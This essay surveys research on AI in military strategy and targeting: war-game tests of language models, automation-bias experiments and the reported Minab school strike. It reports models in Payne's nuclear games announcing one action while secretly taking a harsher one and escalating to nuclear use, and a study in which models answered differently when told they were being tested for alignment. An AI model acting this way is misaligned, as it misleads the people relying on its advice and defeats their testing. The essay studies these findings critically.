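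In July 2025, a team at the Army War College asked Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran on GPT-4o, for a plan for a Pacific war game. The plan looked sound, but thirty minutes into the game the players discovered that it ignored limits on resources, and they nearly lost, according to Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) in *AI Command and Staff*. In another exercise that month, students wrote American policy for a crisis with China without mentioning Taiwan, and the model never suggested mentioning it.

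Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. They call their evidence anecdotal, and two anecdotes about one older model are very weak support for such a general claim, especially since the students had missed Taiwan too. But the first game shows how a plan can pass a quick inspection and still fail in play. A test that only inspects plans would miss that kind of failure.

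### Nuclear crises between language models

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran games in which each side could respond to the other. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, led fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

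On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from an escalation ladder of 30 options, adapted from one by Herman Kahn, that ran from complete surrender through conventional attacks to full nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had replaced.

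At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. The table shows how far each model escalated in the 14 times it led a state, including both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached full strategic war |
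|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates GPT-5.2's recklessness, because both of its strategic wars happened when an accident raised a less extreme choice to the top of the ladder. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war. No model used any of the eight options for giving ground, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the other side to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

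Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. Excluding games against itself, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on the escalation ladder rose from 175, the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, which is above a strategic threat. GPT-5.2 faced Gemini, the weakest player overall, more often in the deadline games, but this can't explain the whole change, because its record against Claude also went from 0–3 to 3–0.

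If deadlines made no difference, four games picked at random from GPT-5.2's twelve would all be losses only about 3 per cent of the time. That is fairly good evidence that something about the deadline games mattered. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a fight for a regime's survival, so we can't be sure it was the deadline. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would help settle this.

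Rival models learned that GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint, and that predicted its behaviour well until GPT-5.2 faced certain defeat. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into strategic war. An AI advisor or a human staff that forecasts an enemy's actions from its past behaviour could make the same mistake.

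The games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more careful. People who know that nobody will die might also use nuclear weapons freely to win. Payne acknowledges that the states were fictional and the victory conditions artificial.

### What such games can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about those models but very little about nuclear crises between people. They see war games mainly as a way to study human judgment under pressure, and consider it a mistake to treat them as a search for the best strategy.

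They also suggest that language models escalate because they learn from public writing about nuclear strategy, which discusses threats and resolve at length but has much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because they want their threats to deter. The private discussions in which officials doubt those threats rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on a different mix of texts and running the same games.

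The criticism is a strong objection to using these games to predict what Washington or Beijing would do, but a much weaker one to using them to study AI advisors, because there the researcher wants to know how the model itself behaves. A commander who asks a model for advice in a crisis should care that it never considers a concession, regardless of why it doesn't.

Models may behave differently in a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model judged 32 scenarios ten times, with and without the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding the sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. The rating fell for all 20 models, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

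The sentence also changed which facts affected the ratings most. The chance of winning had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 with it. A commander who relied on the test results could therefore misjudge what the model would recommend in use. Few testers would give such a blunt hint, though, and Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive. The low average without the hint suggests that these models don't favour war in general, even if the models in Payne's games escalated once a crisis had begun.

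*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English and asks whether the associations of another language could make a model more restrained.

### Comparisons with human players

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and others at Stanford gave human experts and language models the same fictional crisis, a confrontation with China near Taiwan. The 214 national security experts worked in 48 teams to advise the American president, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams of advisers. People and models never played each other. China's response came from a script that the researchers assigned at random.

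The players could choose from 21 actions over two moves, and the researchers designed the game so that no action was best. They compared how often people and models chose each action, so the study measured how closely the models' choices resembled people's, not how well the models planned. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

A match here means no statistically significant difference, which is a fairly loose standard. If half of 48 teams choose an action, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a model could differ noticeably from people and still count as a match. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers told them to play pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", and their simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. That would make them poor stand-ins for a real enemy, whose leaders may have unusual aims.

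Payne cites another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, which found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. Later studies have used different designs. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts an earlier method for scoring escalation to more realistic conflicts, and Payne's games are longer and let each side build a reputation.

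Other recent tests do have winners and losers. One is a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their troops among several battlefields and win each one where they have more troops than the opponent. Suppose each player has 99 troops and there are nine battlefields of equal value. A player who sends 11 troops to each battlefield loses to one who sends 19 to five of them and one to each of the rest. An opponent who expects that second plan can easily beat it too, so a good choice depends on what the other players are likely to do.

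*Not Yet* (2026) reports that human players beat language models in a tournament where entrants divided troops among nine battlefields, even when there were equal numbers of humans and models. The best human entries concentrated on five battlefields but kept some troops in the other four. The models used obvious numerical patterns more often, and their plans were less suited to what opponents did. The result is useful because the game tests the ability to anticipate other people. But entrants submitted their plans in advance, so the tournament did not test whether they could adapt during a battle. A model that first ran a large simulation of likely entries might also do much better.

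*WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested a language-model agent against demonstration programs in a computer war game. Across 16 scenarios, the agent won an average of 19 per cent of its games against the red side's program and 63 per cent against the blue side's. In one scenario it won every game against blue and none against red. This gap suggests that the scenarios favoured one side or that one program was much stronger, so an overall win rate would be a poor measure of the agent's skill.

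The most favourable figure comes from developers who tested their own product. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that military models trained on data including 500,000 battles since 1900 won 62.3 per cent of the time against plans written by people. The result is worth following up, but a written plan can't respond to a surprise the way its author could.

### The case that AI will surpass human strategists

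These tests have many flaws, but there is a good case that AI will become better than people at military strategy. The DASH tools took two weeks to build, and the best of them already wrote feasible plans far more reliably than the human participants. Payne's models bluffed, built reputations and often predicted each other well. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than announced once the crisis became nuclear. Programs already beat the best human players at several games with bluffing and hidden information. If software can search more options, remember every detail and practise far more than any general, people are unlikely to stay ahead for long.

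AI could also change how a headquarters works. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study by Jensen and Strohmeyer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the American staff system dates from Napoleon and is too slow. Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three designs for smaller staffs with AI agents and judge the one they call "Adaptive" the most effective and resilient. They expect such staffs to produce better options faster and to be harder for China to disrupt than a large central headquarters. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which makes Donovan, so both had an interest in this conclusion.

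Richards and Arrington also favour smaller staffs but worry about cutting too far, because spare people help a headquarters keep working when a network fails or a section chief is lost. Jensen and Strohmeyer partly accept this, since they want officers who can check the AI's recommendations and take over from it.

The biggest gap in the case is that no one has an exact simulator of war for AI planners to practice in, like the ones that game-playing programs train in. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the Air Force hopes to build war games in which AI agents represent every unit and commander and play against each other or against people. But Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for the American side. He suggested that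 AI versions of commanders might help. If those versions learn mainly from public writing about strategy, Panda and Reddie's worry applies to them too. China also hasn't fought a major war recently, so there is little evidence for checking whether a simulated Chinese commander is realistic.

This makes it likely that AI will stay ahead on problems with known constraints, like those in DASH 3. AI may plausibly also be superior against a thinking enemy, but the argument for that is mostly extrapolated from games and from tests that didn't measure performance against one.

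### What a decisive test would need

The table shows how far the main tests are from measuring success against an enemy who adapts.

| Test | What counted | Who or what decided it | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 3 | Viable, tactically valid plans | The Air Force | None mentioned |
| Lamparth and colleagues' crisis | Similarity to human choices | The researchers' statistics | A script |
| Payne's games | Winning, and level of escalation | The game's rules | Another language model |
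| Colonel Blotto | Beating other entries | The game's rules | Plans submitted in advance |

WARBENCH, which had AI judges score written plans, also had no live opponent.

A decisive test would put human staffs, AI planners and staffs with AI advisors against the same skilled human opponents. All of them would need time to practise and equally well-prepared data. The opponents should be free to lie, plant false reports and try moves the designers hadn't listed. Umpires who don't know which side used AI should decide the results. The organizers shouldn't rescue a side that loses early, as the organizers of Millennium Challenge 2002 did.

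The same opponents would also need to play many rounds, study the records and be rewarded for finding weaknesses. Suppose an AI planner wins 80 per cent of its early games and 40 per cent of its later ones. Its average of 60 per cent looks good, but the opponents have learned to beat it. The testers should report the trend as well as the average. They could test a fixed planner to see how exploitable it is, then run another version of the test in which its developers can update it between rounds.

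Testers need about 190 independent games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, that a planner wins 60 per cent of the time rather than 50. They need about 30 if it wins 75 per cent of the time. With 21 games, as in Payne's study, the margin of error on a win rate near 50 per cent is about 21 percentage points.

No military could run 190 exercises the size of Millennium Challenge. Short computer games could provide that many trials, and a few larger exercises could test whether the results hold with real staffs, broken communications and tired people. Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon make one headquarters a testbed for different AI-enabled staffs. That headquarters would be a good place for the larger exercises if it also had an opponent whose job was to beat the staffs.

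## How people rely on AI advice in military decisions

Even an AI advisor that won such a test would help a commander only if the commander followed its good advice and rejected its bad advice. Calibrated trust means relying on advice in proportion to its reliability.

Trusting automated systems too much or too little can kill people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missiles killed three airmen on their own side, two British and one American. The system's automatic identification had failed, and its crews usually left it on its automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of too little trust, because the ship's combat system had correctly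 identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected its answer. The Navy's inquiry described something closer to a misreading, in which the system showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

Suppose an AI advisor correctly classifies aircraft as hostile or not 90 per cent of the time, an officer working alone does so 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

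| What the officer does | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Ignores the advisor | 20% |
| Always follows the advisor | 10% |
| Always knows which of them is right when they disagree | 2% |

The officer and the advisor disagree 26 per cent of the time, and the advisor is right in 69 per cent of those cases. An officer with no other evidence should therefore follow the advice. To do better than the advisor alone, the officer has to recognize some of the cases where the advisor is wrong.

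### Experiments on accepting and refusing advice

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft, with seven or ten seconds each, and decided whether each plane was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and the person could change theirs. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

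People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate how well they understand it. These figures don't directly measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, because switching isn't a mistake when the advice is right. The 16 per cent figure is also less certain than the other two because few people scored near the top of the scale.

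In 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
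| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice after receiving it | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Didn't switch after correct AI advice, share of all AI trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion, meaning an unjustified refusal to use good advice, and conclude that it is much more common than automation bias. Their totals cast doubt on this. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, which makes about 1,580 trials. This is close to the 1,592 they counted, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected its advice.

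The evidence on wrong advice is better. Cadets followed it less than half as often, and they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advisor was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in training. The public responded to the two descriptions almost identically. West Point's training may explain this, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had already appeared, and were much better at the task. They were students, and no lives were at stake. The experiment couldn't test whether people overlook a danger when the AI fails to mention it, which could matter more in a headquarters.

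The largest military experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians were likely to die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information removed this difference and that the team found no automation bias.

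This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. But people can trust an AI less than a human analyst and still trust it too much, if they also trust the analyst too much. More detail also made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are good.

A passage quoted under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think such reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept. If so, a survey of individual soldiers would miss the problem, because an officer who approves every target above a set score may just be following orders.

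Surveys of attitudes are a weaker guide to what officers do. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems with randomly varied features. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when people shared control with the AI and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. These preferences are sensible, but nobody in the survey had to accept or reject any advice. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers may approve such systems without trusting them.

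Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong, which is several times the rate Kahn and colleagues found. Applying the figure to officers in general would be a mistake without knowing what the task was, how hard the errors were to spot and how often the machine had been right before.

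### The strike on the school in Minab

The most prominent real case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how Maven, running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and rank targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that information reached senior commanders in minutes, when it used to take hours or days.

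A pace of a thousand targets a day doesn't by itself show that the checking was hasty. Although this averages one target every 86 seconds, a staff with 20 people on duty at all times could have given each target nearly half an hour of one person's attention. Staffs had also probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

That day two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the dead were children.

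The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the Iran school strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

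Most public information about the causes comes from a September Bloomberg investigation, which cited officials involved in the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the causes Bloomberg reported as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates this, since AI was one of four reported causes and the Pentagon has published no conclusion. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

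Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

Palantir and Bloomberg could both be right. If the military's records listed the school as a military building, Maven could have worked as designed and still recommended it. Three failures could have led to the strike, and investigators would need different evidence for each.

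| Failure | What it would mean in Minab | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The records wrongly listed the school as a military site | The date and source of each record and image |
| AI tool | Maven had good records and recommended the school anyway | A log of what went into Maven and what came out |
| Checking | People could have found out that it was a school but didn't | Records of who reviewed the target and what warnings they had |

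The press reports point to bad intelligence and weak checking much more than to Maven mishandling good data. Outdated records can lead to such a strike without any AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

People may also have checked the target less carefully because Maven's software had recommended it. Investigators could test this by comparing how often analysts caught outdated records before and after they started using Maven.

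### Why a human decision may not correct the advisor

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab, according to EconoTimes. Even if he is right, that person may have had no good way to notice the mistake. There are several possible reasons, some with much better evidence than others.

Lack of time is one reason people may rely on AI advice. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. This is modest evidence that pressure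 makes people rely on AI, though it is reasonable to rely more on advice when you can see less.

A reliable advisor can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation studies which found that people made more errors of this kind with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate advisor can still reduce the total number of errors. If an advisor is wrong 10 per cent of the time and officers catch half its mistakes, the final error rate is 5 per cent. If a new advisor is wrong only 2 per cent of the time but officers catch just a tenth of its mistakes, the final rate is 1.8 per cent. The officers' checks then lower the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 5 points before.

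The advisor may also remove the best option before anyone sees the list. *Stop Saying "AI" (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026)* warns that how such systems frame a choice can weaken people's judgment. Psychologists have known since the early 1980s that framing affects decisions, but none of the military experiments above measured what happens when an AI leaves out a good option.

A list of targets leaves out the option of not attacking. Shereshevsky points out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and that armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons or because they can't attack every target. In his illustration, a human team finds 100 targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An officer could check every target correctly and still take part in far more destruction than anyone originally intended. Shereshevsky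 says this argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies in such wars would be much more restrained without AI.

Several people checking a plan may all rely on the same model. If three reviewers each miss a certain mistake 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all accept the answer of one model that misses it 20 per cent of the time, all three will miss it 20 per cent of the time. Different programs can also share blind spots, as several Go programs did when they had the same exploitable weakness. It is unknown how often shared errors mislead military staffs.

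The evidence is weakest for the claim that officers will lose their skills. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop judgment by making decisions themselves and gradually lose it if they keep deferring to software. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar worry about "moral deskilling". Both are plausible, since most skills need practice, but neither source measures a decline among officers who use AI.

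### Remedies for misplaced trust

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want independent red teams, which have long been used to find flaws in plans, to check AI advice too. In a fast campaign, a red team can check only a sample. If 2 per cent of 1,000 targets are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance. Sampling is a good way to discover that a target list is unreliable, but it would probably miss any particular school on the list. The team also needs the authority to make commanders respond to its findings. In the 1964 war games, the experts who played Hanoi gave a useful warning, and officials went ahead without answering it.

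Stating assumptions and giving them expiry dates would most directly address the reported causes in Minab. Each target could carry the date of its latest image and the reason for believing it is military, and the software could block approval once the image was too old. This would help whether the original mistake came from a person or a model. However, it would require more satellite time, busy staff might renew the dates without checking the images, and someone checking a new image might still fail to recognize a school.

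*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) proposes competing advisors. Several independently developed AI systems would study the same problem, and a person would step in when they disagreed. The paper compares this to the artillery's rule that two people must calculate a shot separately. Suppose two advisors each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree 18 per cent of the time and agree on a wrong answer only 1 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, they never disagree, so the person gets no warning about the 10 per cent of answers that are wrong.

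The proposal depends on how independent the advisors are. Models from different companies could all misidentify a school as a barracks if they used the same outdated database. The method also fits poorly with Hill and Blair's main hope, which is that AI will find brilliant plans that look reckless to experts, as Ulysses Grant's plan to take Vicksburg did in 1863. If only one advisor finds such a plan, its recommendation will conflict with the others, and the decision will go back to a person who can't see why the plan is good.

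A military could measure how well its officers' trust in AI advice matches the advice's reliability by recording when they accept or override it, but it would also need to find out who was right, which is difficult. A staff may never learn that it hit the wrong building, and it rarely learns what would have happened if it had attacked a target it rejected. Exercises can partly solve this, because the organizers can plant errors in the advice and count how many the officers catch. The military shouldn't require a particular override rate, though, because officers would meet it by rejecting a few harmless recommendations.

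Exercises without AI would keep officers in practice and prepare them for a network failure. They would also show how well a staff performs without the advisor, which is needed to judge the advisor's value. Nobody has shown how many such exercises officers need, and each one takes time from learning to use the AI well. The exercises are probably still worth holding because an enemy has strong reason to attack the network.

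### When checking is too slow

Hill and Blair argue that a military that checks AI advice at human speed could lose to one that doesn't. They think officers would either approve everything or slow the system down until it no longer gave an advantage. They cite a 2024 simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders' hesitation over AI recommendations slowed their decisions.

This argument is serious for some targets. If a missile launcher stays in one place for 15 minutes, a staff that needs 20 minutes to check the target will never hit it, and the launcher's missiles may kill more people than the occasional mistaken strike would. An incoming missile leaves even less time. Summers accepts that armies can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and wants allied governments to agree in advance on which judgments people must still make. For the fastest decisions, people could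 set the rules beforehand and test the system against them, as they already do with automated air defences.

But most of a campaign doesn't move that fast. The school in Minab was at a fixed location, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so analysts could have checked the building in the weeks before without giving Iran any advantage in speed.
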